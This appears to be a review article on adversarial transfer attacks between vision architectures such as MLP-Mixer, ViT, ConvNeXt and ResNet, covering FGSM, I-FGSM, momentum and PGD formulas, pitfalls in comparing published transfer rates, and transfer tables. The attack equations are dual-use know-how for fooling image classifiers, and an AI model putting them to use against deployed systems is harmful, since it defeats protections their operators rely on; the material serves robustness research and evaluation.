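# Adversarial transfer between MLP-Mixers, convolution-attention hybrids and ConvNeXt-style networks

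## What transfer attacks are and how the compared networks are built

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that an image classifier mislabels it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Standard attacks use the classifier's gradients to compute the change, which normally requires access to its weights. But an adversarial example made on one network often fools a separately trained network whose weights the attacker has never had. This is called adversarial transfer, and it means that keeping a classifier's weights secret does not by itself protect it.

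Convolutional networks dominated image recognition through the 2010s, until the Vision Transformer (ViT) ended that dominance in 2020. MLP-Mixer followed in 2021, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network rebuilt with ideas from transformers, in 2022. Many designs that combine convolution with the transformer's attention layers appeared around the same time. These networks differ in how they turn pixels into features, how they move information across the image, and how they were trained. Adversarial examples transfer between some of them far more easily than between others, but it is hard to tell which of these differences is responsible.

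### The attack

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label, with $f(x)=y$. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, define an untargeted adversarial example as an image $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$ close to $x$ for which $f(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\neq y$. (A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.) "Close" usually means that no pixel value moves by more than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

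$$\|x^{\mathrm{adv}}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each colour value of a pixel may change by at most 8.

A transfer test needs two networks. The attacker computes adversarial examples from the gradients of a source model (many papers say "surrogate") and then tries them on a target model. The transfer rate is the percentage of them that the target misclassifies. This count includes images that the target would have got wrong anyway, so a target with 80% accuracy on clean images starts at 20% before any attack. A corrected transfer rate takes those errors out. Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models*, do it by counting only the $N_c$ images that both source and target classify correctly when clean:

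$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{100}{N_c}\,\#\{k : f_{\text{target}}(x_k^{\mathrm{adv}})\neq y_k\}$$

The attacks themselves are short. All of them use a loss $J(x,y)$, which is large when the source gives the correct label a low probability, and its gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives for every pixel value the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), spends the whole budget in one step, moving each pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$:

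$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The iterated version (I-FGSM) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result back into the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\},\qquad x_0 = x$$

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced it as the "basic iterative method", with steps of 1/255 and a number of iterations that depended on the budget (ten for 8/255, twenty for 16/255). Later work often sets $\alpha=\varepsilon/T$ for $T$ iterations, which makes the clipping unnecessary. Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same update from a random starting point near $x$. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD still needs the clipping, because the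 starting point is already displaced from $x$ and the step size can be chosen freely.

Adversarial training uses the same maximization as a defence. For each training image, the trainer computes an adversarial example, then updates the weights on that example instead of the clean image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates this as finding the weights that minimize the loss the attacker maximizes.

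The momentum variant (MI-FGSM) of Dong and colleagues keeps a running sum $g$ of normalized gradients and steps along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

With $\mu=0$ this is I-FGSM again. Momentum was added because of a trade-off between fooling the source and transferring to other networks. FGSM treats the loss as linear around the image, which fails at larger budgets, so it often fails to fool even the source. I-FGSM almost always fools the source, but it greedily follows the gradient, and Dong and colleagues argue that it ends in local maxima specific to that network, so the perturbation overfits the source. Their results fit this explanation. With the convolutional network Inception-v3 as source, FGSM fooled the source on 72% of images and Inception-v4 on 28%, I-FGSM fooled them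 on 100% and 23%, and MI-FGSM on 100% and 49%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that I-FGSM's success rate falls as the number of iterations increases, while MI-FGSM's levels off. A transfer rate therefore depends on the attack as well as on the source and target.

### Tokens and the two kinds of mixing

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of a vision network into two operations. Channel mixing combines the features at each image position separately, while token mixing moves information between positions. A layer can do either or both at once.

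A token is the vector that represents one position or patch. In ViT and Mixer the tokens come from a patch embedding, which cuts the image into non-overlapping squares of $P\times P$ pixels, flattens each square and multiplies it by one learned matrix, the same for all squares. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives

$$S = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224\times 224}{16\times 16} = 14\times 14 = 196$$

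tokens at the usual sizes. Each 16×16 patch holds $16\cdot16\cdot3=768$ colour values. In code the operation is a convolution whose stride equals its kernel size, so that neighbouring windows never overlap.

After the embedding, most of these networks repeat a block that Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, named the metaformer. For a table $X$ with one row per token and one column per channel it reads

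$$Y = X + \mathrm{TokenMixer}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)),\qquad Z = Y + \sigma(\mathrm{Norm}(Y)W_1)W_2$$

where Norm rescales the features and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity. The second half is the channel mixing, a two-layer perceptron (MLP) that treats every token alike. The token mixer in the first half is a slot that designers can fill with almost anything.

### One image through five networks

**ResNet-50** is the older convolutional standard and has no patch embedding. Its stem is a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling layer that halves the resolution again, so the 224×224 image becomes a 56×56 grid with 64 channels. Sixteen blocks follow in four stages, on grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, while the channels grow from 256 to 2,048. Information moves between positions through 3×3 convolutions:

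$$Y_{i,j,c} = \sum_{p,q=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{c'} W_{p,q,c',c}\; X_{i+p,\,j+q,\,c'}$$

The weights $W$ are local, since the sum includes only the nine nearest positions, and they are the same at every position $(i,j)$. The inner sum over $c'$ mixes channels in the same operation.

**ViT-B/16**, from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, turns the image into 196 tokens of 768 numbers. It then adds one learned "class" token, for 197 in all, and a learned position embedding to each. The tokens pass through twelve identical layers with no loss of resolution, and the classifier reads the final state of the class token. Token mixing is self-attention. In each of the layer's 12 heads,

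$$Y = A\,V,\qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad Q=XW_Q,\; K=XW_K,\; V=XW_V$$

with $d=64$. The mixing weights are the entries of the 197×197 matrix $A$, and the network computes them afresh from each image. Any position can draw on any other from the first layer onward. For an attacker this means that a perturbation can alter the routing of information as well as its content.

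**Mixer-B/16** starts from the same 196 tokens of 768 channels and also has twelve layers of constant size, but it contains no attention. Its token mixer is an MLP that runs down each column of the table, that is, over all 196 values of one channel:

$$U_{:,c} = X_{:,c} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{:,c}\big),\qquad c = 1,\dots,768$$

Here $W_1$ is a 384×196 matrix and $W_2$ is 196×384. After training, both stay the same for every image, and all 768 channels share them. Because of this sharing, the two matrices hold only about 150,000 weights, compared with 4.7 million in the channel-mixing MLP of the same layer. Tolstikhin and colleagues remark that the network is formally a very special convolutional network whose kernels span the whole image and repeat across channels.

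In practice, Mixer behaves quite differently from an ordinary convolutional network. For an experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained Mixer-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on images with shuffled patches and shuffled pixels within each patch, using the same permutation for every image. The ResNet's accuracy fell considerably, but Mixer's was unaffected, because its equations don't depend on which positions are neighbours. When the researchers shuffled pixels across the entire image, Mixer's accuracy fell by roughly 45% and the ResNet's by roughly 75%.

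**ConvMixer** keeps the patch embedding and the constant resolution but does its mixing with convolutions alone. Trockman and Kolter (2022), in *Patches Are All You Need?*, built it to test whether the success of ViT came from attention or from patches. Its best version on ImageNet, ConvMixer-1536/20, uses patches of 7×7 pixels, so the image becomes a 32×32 grid of 1,024 tokens with 1,536 channels and stays that size through twenty layers. The token mixer is a depthwise convolution, which gives each channel its own small kernel $K^{(c)}$ and never combines channels:

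$$D_{i,j,c} = \sum_{p,q=-4}^{4} K^{(c)}_{p,q}\; X_{i+p,\,j+q,\,c}$$

The kernel is 9×9, so each output depends on 81 positions. A nonlinearity, batch normalization and a residual connection follow, and then a 1×1 convolution mixes the channels.

**ConvNeXt-T**, the smallest standard model in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao et al., 2022), uses the same depthwise equation with a 7×7 kernel. It also begins with non-overlapping patches, but they are only 4×4 pixels, which gives a 56×56 grid with 96 channels. It then downsamples in stages, as ResNet-50 does, to a 7×7 grid. The term "patch embedding" therefore covers patches from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels.

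### What ConvNeXt changed

ConvNeXt is useful here because its designers published each step in turning ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt, along with the resulting accuracy on ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images). Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 as first trained | 76.1 |
| New training recipe | 78.8 |
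| Blocks per stage from (3, 4, 6, 3) to (3, 3, 9, 3) | 79.4 |
| 4×4 patch stem | 79.5 |
| Depthwise convolution | 78.3 |
| Initial width from 64 to 96 channels | 80.5 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 80.6 |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of the block | 79.9 |
| Kernel from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6 |
| GELU in place of ReLU | 80.6 |
| One activation per block | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4 |
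| LayerNorm in place of BatchNorm | 81.5 |
| Separate downsampling layers | 82.0 |

A ResNet block reduces the number of channels before its 3×3 convolution and increases it afterwards. An inverted bottleneck instead expands the channels and then reduces them. In the final ConvNeXt block, two 1×1 convolutions do this, going from 96 channels to 384 and back, which is the same pattern as in a transformer's MLP. GELU is similar to ReLU, the standard nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, but smoother. BatchNorm rescales features using statistics from a whole batch of images, while LayerNorm uses statistics from a single image.

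Before any change to the architecture, the training recipe raised accuracy by 2.7 points, almost half of the total gain of 5.8. It extends training from 90 epochs to 300, switches to the AdamW optimizer, and adds label smoothing, stochastic depth (skipping layers at random during training) and heavy augmentation. The augmentation methods are Mixup and CutMix, which blend two training images, RandAugment, which applies random distortions, and random erasing. Liu and colleagues took nearly all of this from the recipes for two transformers, DeiT (a ViT trained on ImageNet-1K alone) and Swin (which confines attention to local windows).

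None of these figures concerns adversarial examples, and accuracy is a poor guide to which design changes matter for transfer. The patch stem changed accuracy by 0.15 points, less than the spread between training runs with different random seeds, but it could still change the shape of the perturbations that the network's gradients produce. The order of the steps also matters, because each one shows what a change adds given all the changes above it. The designers note, for example, that LayerNorm does badly in an unmodified ResNet.

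### Hybrids, ResMLP and PoolFormer

A hybrid contains both attention layers and convolution layers beyond the patch embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues included one in the ViT paper. It runs the image through a ResNet-50 and gives the transformer the resulting feature map, one token per position. A 224×224 image yields 49 tokens if the map comes from the last ResNet stage and 196 if it comes from the stage before. Later hybrids insert convolutions inside the transformer blocks or put attention into the late stages of a convolutional pyramid. Some researchers use the term more loosely. Liu and colleagues also describe Swin's local windows as a hybrid approach, although Swin's blocks mix tokens only by attention.

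ResMLP is a close relative of Mixer. According to *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021), a survey of MLP networks for vision, ResMLP replaces Mixer's two-layer token-mixing MLP with a single matrix over positions, and replaces LayerNorm with a learned scale and shift for each feature.

PoolFormer fills the metaformer's slot with an operator that has no weights at all. Each token receives the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood minus itself:

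$$T'_{:,i,j} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{p,q=-1}^{1} T_{:,\,i+p,\,j+q} \;-\; T_{:,i,j}$$

PoolFormer's pooling step subtracts the token itself because the residual connection adds it back. The network has a pyramid structure and transformer-like blocks, but its stem is an overlapping 7×7 convolution with stride 4, so it does not cut the image into separate patches.

In a type of experiment that is rare in this literature, Yu and colleagues changed only the token mixer in the smallest PoolFormer and kept the rest of the network and the training recipe fixed. Accuracy was 74.3% with no token mixing in the blocks, 75.8% with a frozen random matrix over all positions, 77.2% with pooling and 78.1% with depthwise convolution. Attention in the last two stages gave 81.0%, but with 39% more parameters. They conclude that the block layout matters more than the operator inside it. The results support this for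 accuracy but don't show whether transfer follows the same pattern, which the same experimental design would be a good way to test.

### Factors that change together

Trockman and Kolter complained in 2022 that papers on new vision networks credited their accuracy to the new mixing operator, when the networks had also adopted patch embeddings. Their own ConvMixer partly shares this problem because its patches are 7 pixels wide and DeiT's are 16. Doubling the patch width to 14 lowered the accuracy of ConvMixer-1536/20 from 81.4% to 78.9%. They trained ResNets with exactly ConvMixer's recipe, so training differences don't confound that comparison. Liu and colleagues provide another closely matched comparison. Their ConvNeXt variant with a 14×14 grid at every depth reaches 82.0%, compared with 81.8% for a ViT of the same size trained with DeiT's recipe.

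Such pairs are exceptions. The table lists the networks as their designers built and trained them. "Constant" resolution means that the grid stays the same size throughout the network, and "pyramid" means that it shrinks from stage to stage. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images and which the ConvNeXt paper calls ImageNet-22K. JFT-300M is a private Google collection of about 300 million images.

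| Network | Token mixer | Stem | Resolution | Usual training recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 3×3 convolution (also mixes channels) | Overlapping 7×7 convolution, then pooling | Pyramid | ImageNet-1K, 90 epochs |
| ViT-B/16 | Self-attention | 16×16 patches | Constant | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M with Adam, then fine-tuning |
| ResNet–ViT hybrid | Convolution, then self-attention | ResNet stages | Pyramid, then constant | As ViT |
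| Mixer-B/16 | Two-layer MLP over all positions | 16×16 patches | Constant | ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21k, 300 epochs, Adam, RandAugment, Mixup; or JFT-300M without them |
| ResMLP-B24 | One linear layer over all positions | 16×16 or 8×8 patches | Constant | ImageNet-1K, 400 epochs |
| ConvMixer-1536/20 | 9×9 depthwise convolution | 7×7 patches | Constant | ImageNet-1K, 150 epochs, AdamW, heavy augmentation |
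| PoolFormer-S12 | 3×3 average pooling | Overlapping 7×7 convolution, stride 4 | Pyramid | ImageNet-1K, 300 epochs, AdamW, heavy augmentation |
| ConvNeXt-T | 7×7 depthwise convolution | 4×4 patches | Pyramid | ImageNet-1K, 300 epochs, AdamW, heavy augmentation; or ImageNet-21k pretraining |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are both convolutional pyramids, but they differ in token mixer, stem and training recipe, so a gap between their transfer rates could come from any of the three. ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 differ less, since they share the same stem and constant grid, but researchers usually attack public weights, which may have been trained on different data. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) measured transfer between ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and Mixers trained only on ImageNet-1K. They concede that with public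 models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

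## Why published transfer rates are hard to compare

Two studies can attack the same pair of networks with the same perturbation budget and report transfer rates that differ by a factor of twelve. Benz and colleagues made adversarial examples on Mixer-B/16 at ε = 16/255 and found that ResNet-50 misclassified 32.0% of them. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 2.6% for nominally the same test, which served as a baseline for an attack that masks the inputs of Mixer's layers. The architectures have the same names in both papers, so something else must explain the difference.

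### Clean errors and the choice of images

Suppose the target misclassifies a share $E_{\text{clean}}$ of the images before the attack and $E_{\text{adv}}$ after it. The second figure is the uncorrected transfer rate, and it has two parts:

$$E_{\text{adv}} = s\,E_{\text{clean}} + r\,(1-E_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $r$ is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors, and $s$ is the share of the original errors that are still errors afterwards. A reader who has only the two error rates doesn't know $s$. Setting it to 1 gives the usual correction:

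$$r = \frac{E_{\text{adv}}-E_{\text{clean}}}{1-E_{\text{clean}}}$$

This assumes that every image the target misclassifies when clean stays misclassified when perturbed. That is reasonable, but a perturbation computed on another network will occasionally push an image back to its correct label, and the formula then gives too low a value for $r$.

Before any attack, ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.0% of the images that Benz and colleagues used. If all of those images stay misclassified under attack, their 32.0% error rate means that $r$, the share of initially correct images that become misclassified, is (0.320 − 0.070)/0.930, or about 26.9%. If the attack instead corrected every original error, $r$ would be 34.4%. The true value lies between the two, almost certainly near the lower end.

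The formula removes only the target's errors. The source, Mixer-B/16, misclassifies 13.8% of the same clean images, and those stay in the count. Iijima and colleagues' corrected rate excludes both models' errors, but computing it requires the result for each image.

Other researchers filter the images beforehand. Lyu and colleagues drew 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set that about thirty networks all classify correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, used 500 images that every source and target network in the comparison classifies correctly. This makes $E_{\text{clean}}$ zero, so the published rate needs no correction. But images that so many networks classify correctly are probably easier than average, and I-FGSM or PGD would have to push them further to cross a decision boundary. A filtered rate should therefore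 be lower than a corrected rate on unfiltered images, even with identical networks and attacks.

### The budget

Most transfer studies have used ε = 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues object that a perturbation this large can lower accuracy just by degrading the image, whether or not the two networks share a weakness. They generated seven attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255 and 4/255, then tested them on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The strongest attack's average transfer rate fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255, although at 4/255 it still fooled ResNet-50 on 96.4% of images. PGD's rate fell from 6.2% to 2.8%. The ranking also changed, with BFA, an attack on intermediate features, dropping from second to fourth.

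The drop doesn't show whether degradation was the cause, because a smaller budget would also weaken an attack that exploits a shared weakness. PGD's result at 16/255 is some evidence against the objection. With the same budget as the other attacks, it fooled the targets only 6.2% of the time, so a perturbation of that size isn't enough by itself. A better argument for a smaller budget is that it makes perturbations less visible, though a single limit on pixel changes is a crude measure of visibility. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 attacks and found that perturbations within the same limit differ dramatically in how noticeable they are.

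Some recent work uses smaller budgets. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, use 4/255 for untargeted attacks and keep 16/255 for targeted ones, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues make 4/255 their main setting. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) adds a comparison of the budgets that attacks need to reach a success rate near 50%. MI-FGSM needed 22/255 and a newer attack needed 6/255. This avoids choosing one budget for all attacks, but it requires running each attack at many budgets.

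### Steps and momentum

I-FGSM's transfer rate depends on the number of steps, because the attack overfits the source model as steps increase. Dong and colleagues used ten steps, and most later researchers copied that number as a default.

*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) tested that default with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, as the source. The study kept the networks and the 16/255 budget fixed and varied the number of steps, the step size and the momentum factor. I-FGSM's average transfer rate to the other networks rose from 36.1% at the default setting to 51.6% at its best one, while MI-FGSM's rose only from 55.6% to 56.7%. The advantage of adding momentum, as MI-FGSM does, therefore shrinks from about 20 points to about 5 when each attack runs at its own best setting instead of the default.

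Momentum attacks can also get worse if they run too long. Zheng and colleagues therefore stop several of them at 10 steps but run most other attacks for 200. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of steps, which would show whether a low rate comes from the networks or from an attack that stopped too early or too late.

### Normalization and weights

Image classifiers usually take normalized pixel values, which the software produces by scaling the pixels to the range 0 to 1, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$. An attack should apply its budget $\varepsilon$ to the scaled pixels, before the mean is subtracted. If the code applies it after the division, the largest change to the actual image is $\sigma\varepsilon$. A nominal 16/255 then becomes 8/255 with $\sigma = 0.5$, and 3.6/255 with $\sigma = 0.225$, which is close to the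 usual values for ResNets. Another mistake is to normalize the target's inputs with the source's mean and standard deviation, which raises the target's clean error and makes it look easier to fool.

Models with the same architecture name can also have different weights. Benz and colleagues used the same examples from Mixer-B/16 to attack two models with identical ResNet-50 architectures. The ordinary ImageNet-1K version misclassified 32.0% of them, as already given, while a version pretrained on a very large collection of hashtagged images misclassified 20.5%. The second version's clean error is 3.7%, and correcting for clean error gives rates of 26.9% and 17.4%, respectively.

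### The gap between Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 results

The table sets out the two tests.

| | Benz and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | ImageNet-compatible set from a NeurIPS 2017 competition | 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all tested networks classify correctly |
| ResNet-50's clean errors | 7.0%, counted as successes | None |
| Budget | 16 | 16 |
| Attack | I-FGSM, 7 steps | PGD or MI-FGSM, 50 steps |
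| Weights | ImageNet-1K for both networks | From the TIMM model library, version not stated |
| Published rate | 32.0% | 2.6% with PGD, 9.6% with momentum |
| Corrected rate | About 26.9% | Unchanged |

Clean errors account for about five points, which still leaves a factor of ten between 26.9% and 2.6%. Chance can't explain a gap that large with 1,000 images. The image filter and the larger number of steps should both lower Lyu and colleagues' rate, but neither paper measures by how much. In Zhang and colleagues' step-count tests, the best setting beat the default by a factor of 1.4, so to explain the gap, fifty steps would have to reduce Mixer's transfer rate far more than ten reduced VGG-16's.

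Another pair of results suggests that the number of steps explains only part of the difference. From ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, Benz and colleagues report 17.7%, or about 9.3% after correction. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report 3.0% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B at the same budget, using PGD with ten steps on filtered images. The corrected rate is about three times theirs, although they used only three more steps, so the filter, the weights or the details of the attack may explain the gap.

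Momentum is the only factor whose effect can be isolated from the published numbers. Lyu and colleagues measured transfer with and without momentum, using the same images, networks, budget and number of steps, and momentum raised the transfer rate from 2.6% to 9.6%.

The rest can't be checked from the papers. Lyu and colleagues don't say which TIMM weights they used, and neither description of the transfer test includes the step size or the normalization. If one group applied the budget before normalization and the other after, the two budgets of 16 would not be equivalent. The code that Benz and colleagues released could supply the missing details for their test. Until someone reruns both tests with one setting changed at a time, I-FGSM's 32.0% and PGD's 2.6% are best compared only with other numbers from their own tables.

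### Reading a source-by-target table

Even within one paper, a high transfer rate need not mean that two networks are alike. A table with a row for each source and a column for each target mixes three things:

$$r_{st} = m + a_s + b_t + c_{st}$$

The overall level is $m$. The row effect $a_s$ is high for a source whose examples fool most targets, and the column effect $b_t$ is high for a target that most sources fool. The pair effect $c_{st}$ is the remainder, and only it is evidence that a particular source and target share weaknesses.

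A small table by Wang, Zheng and colleagues shows all of them. The four networks are adversarially trained, the attack is PGD at 4/255, and the entries are percentages. The diagonal entries come from attacking each network with its own gradients.

| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
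| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

Adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fool ViT-B six times as often as they fool ConvNeXt-B. This is mostly because examples from every source transfer poorly to ConvNeXt-B and comparatively well to ViT-B, so it is weak evidence that ResNet-50 resembles ViT-B more than it resembles another convolutional network. The difference between the two targets may not be due to architecture, because the ConvNeXt-B defence dates from 2025 and the others from 2020 and 2022.

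The largest transfer rate is 13.6%, from Swin-B to ViT-B. A least-squares fit of row and column effects to the twelve off-diagonal entries predicts 11.5% for this pair, so the pair effect is about two points. With 500 images, chance could produce a deviation of that size. Separating a pair effect from noise requires repeated measurements, ideally with several independently trained copies of each network.

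Wang, Zheng and colleagues also reduce column effects by dividing each transfer rate by the target's error rate under a direct attack, the diagonal entry in its column. After this division, the 1.4% transfer rate from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B becomes 10% and the 8.4% rate to ViT-B becomes 20%, so the difference between them shrinks from sixfold to twofold.

The choice of source model (the row) can affect transfer rates even more. Against ordinary networks, with a budget of 16/255, PGD's average transfer rate was 6.2% from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 78.5% from an adversarially trained Swin-B. In the table of Benz and colleagues, Mixer-B/16 fools ResNet-50 on 32.0% of images and ViT-B/16 fools it on 31.7%, so the Mixer result is not evidence of a special similarity between Mixer and ResNet.

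### Benchmarks and the 2026 review

Two groups tried to standardize these tests in 2023. Li, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark with 25 networks in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues found that testing only on convolutional networks overestimates transfer, and that the ranking of attacks changes when the targets include other architectures.

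The most extensive comparison so far is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026). They sorted more than a hundred attacks into six categories and reran them under common settings: 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. They usually generated the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on three other convolutional networks, four networks of the transformer family and five defences. None of the targets is an MLP-Mixer or a ConvNeXt, so the benchmark doesn't include the missing rates for those networks.

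Its main finding is that several newer attacks do worse than the older ones they were meant to improve on. VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also samples gradients around the image, averages 52.7%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM average 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. But the attacks also use different amounts of computation, which complicates the comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, VMI-FGSM uses 20 additional samples at every step, while AI-FGTM's update uses a single gradient. Zhao and colleagues had already shown that, among attacks that transform the input image, the earliest beat all its successors once each could use the same number of image copies.

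Wang, Ge and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, to compare attacks within a category before comparing across categories, and to test on a varied set of convolutional networks, transformers and defences. For ResNets they recommend the newer torchvision weights, which were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust. This suits new work, but ResNet-50 results from before and after the switch involve different target models. They also advise saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them, since a real attacker has to submit an image file. PNG only requires whole-number pixel values, whereas JPEG compression discards detail and can remove part of the perturbation.

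The benchmark's success rate counts images that the target misclassifies even without an attack. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against its adversarially trained target, compared with 19.4%, 15.7% and 28.1% against Swin. This is probably because the adversarially trained network misclassifies nearly 40% of the images before any attack, not because it is easier to fool. If so, its corrected transfer rate is close to zero. The averages also include ResNet-50, which the attacker has full access to. Excluding it lowers I-FGSM's average from 27.7% to 21.7%.

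## MLP-Mixer as source and target

ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 differ mainly in their token mixer, so comparing their transfer rates is about as close as public models come to isolating the effect of that component. Benz and colleagues published this comparison in 2021, and several later studies have added Mixer or the related ResMLP as targets.

### Transfer between ViT, Mixer and ResNet

Benz and colleagues ran I-FGSM for seven steps at ε = 16/255 on 1,000 images, using each of eight networks as both source and target. The table shows the results for six networks and leaves out two ResNets with extra pretraining. Each cell gives the published rate, followed in parentheses by the rate corrected for the target's clean errors, which are in the last row. All values are percentages.

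| Source | ViT-B | ViT-L | Mixer-B | Mixer-L | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 100 | 84.7 (82.9) | 48.8 (40.6) | 50.5 (38.1) | 40.9 (29.4) | 31.7 (26.6) |
| ViT-L | 90.9 (90.0) | 99.9 | 45.7 (37.0) | 48.0 (35.0) | 40.8 (29.3) | 30.9 (25.7) |
| Mixer-B | 33.9 (27.1) | 25.3 (16.3) | 100 | 89.1 (86.4) | 40.8 (29.3) | 32.0 (26.9) |
| Mixer-L | 27.7 (20.3) | 20.1 (10.5) | 80.3 (77.1) | 99.7 | 38.2 (26.2) | 28.4 (23.0) |
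| ResNet-18 | 18.2 (9.8) | 14.7 (4.5) | 28.9 (17.5) | 35.6 (19.5) | 100 | 81.6 (80.2) |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 (9.3) | 13.6 (3.2) | 28.4 (16.9) | 34.5 (18.1) | 80.6 (76.8) | 100 |
| Clean error | 9.3 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 7.0 |

Adversarial examples from Mixer-B and ViT-B transfer to ResNet-50 at almost the same rate, 26.9% and 26.6% respectively. Against ResNet-18, their rates differ by 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that attention doesn't change a network's gradients in a way that helps or hinders transfer to convolutional networks.

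MLP-Mixers are more vulnerable than ViTs as targets. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fool Mixer-B on 16.9% of images and ViT-B on 9.3%. Chance would account for two or three points of that 7.6-point gap. ResNet-18 gives nearly the same gap. The gap is wider between the large models, at 18.1% for Mixer-L and 3.2% for ViT-L.

Adversarial examples transfer far better within each family than across families, which Benz and colleagues take as a sign that related networks learn similar features. They also conclude that ViT is the most robust of the three families to transfer attacks and that convolutional networks are the least robust. The result for convolutional networks depends on the choice of sources, because four of the eight are ResNets, and ResNets fool each other very easily. Among the base-size models and ResNet-50, attacks from other families have an average corrected rate of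 18% against ViT-B, 27% against ResNet-50 and 29% against Mixer-B, so by this measure Mixer-B is no more robust than ResNet-50.

Adversarial examples made on ViT-B also fool Mixer-B (40.6%) more often than ResNet-50 (26.6%). This may reflect a weakness shared by the two patch-based networks, but three networks are too few to separate that from differences in how well each network works as a source and how easily it is fooled as a target. Any three pairwise similarities can be reproduced by assigning each network one number and adding the numbers for each pair. A separate test in the same paper provides better evidence. Benz and colleagues attacked each network directly and recorded its accuracy on each class. The class-by-class accuracies of ViT and Mixer were relatively similar, as were those of the two ResNets.

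### What the swap from attention to an MLP explains

The equal source rates suggest that replacing attention with an MLP has little effect on how well a network's adversarial examples fool ResNets. The target rates are harder to interpret because only the ViTs in the table had ImageNet-21K pretraining. Benz and colleagues attacked ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K alone, but only directly, so the transfer table has no ViT whose training data matches Mixer's.

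Transfer also varies with the size of the source Mixer. Adversarial examples made on Mixer-B fool ViT-B on 27.1% of images, and those made on Mixer-L on 20.3%. This difference is almost as large as the one between Mixer-B and ViT-B when both are attacked from ResNet-50. Mixer-L is also less accurate than Mixer-B on ImageNet (71.8% compared with 76.5%), so the difference may reflect how well each network trained more than how large it is.

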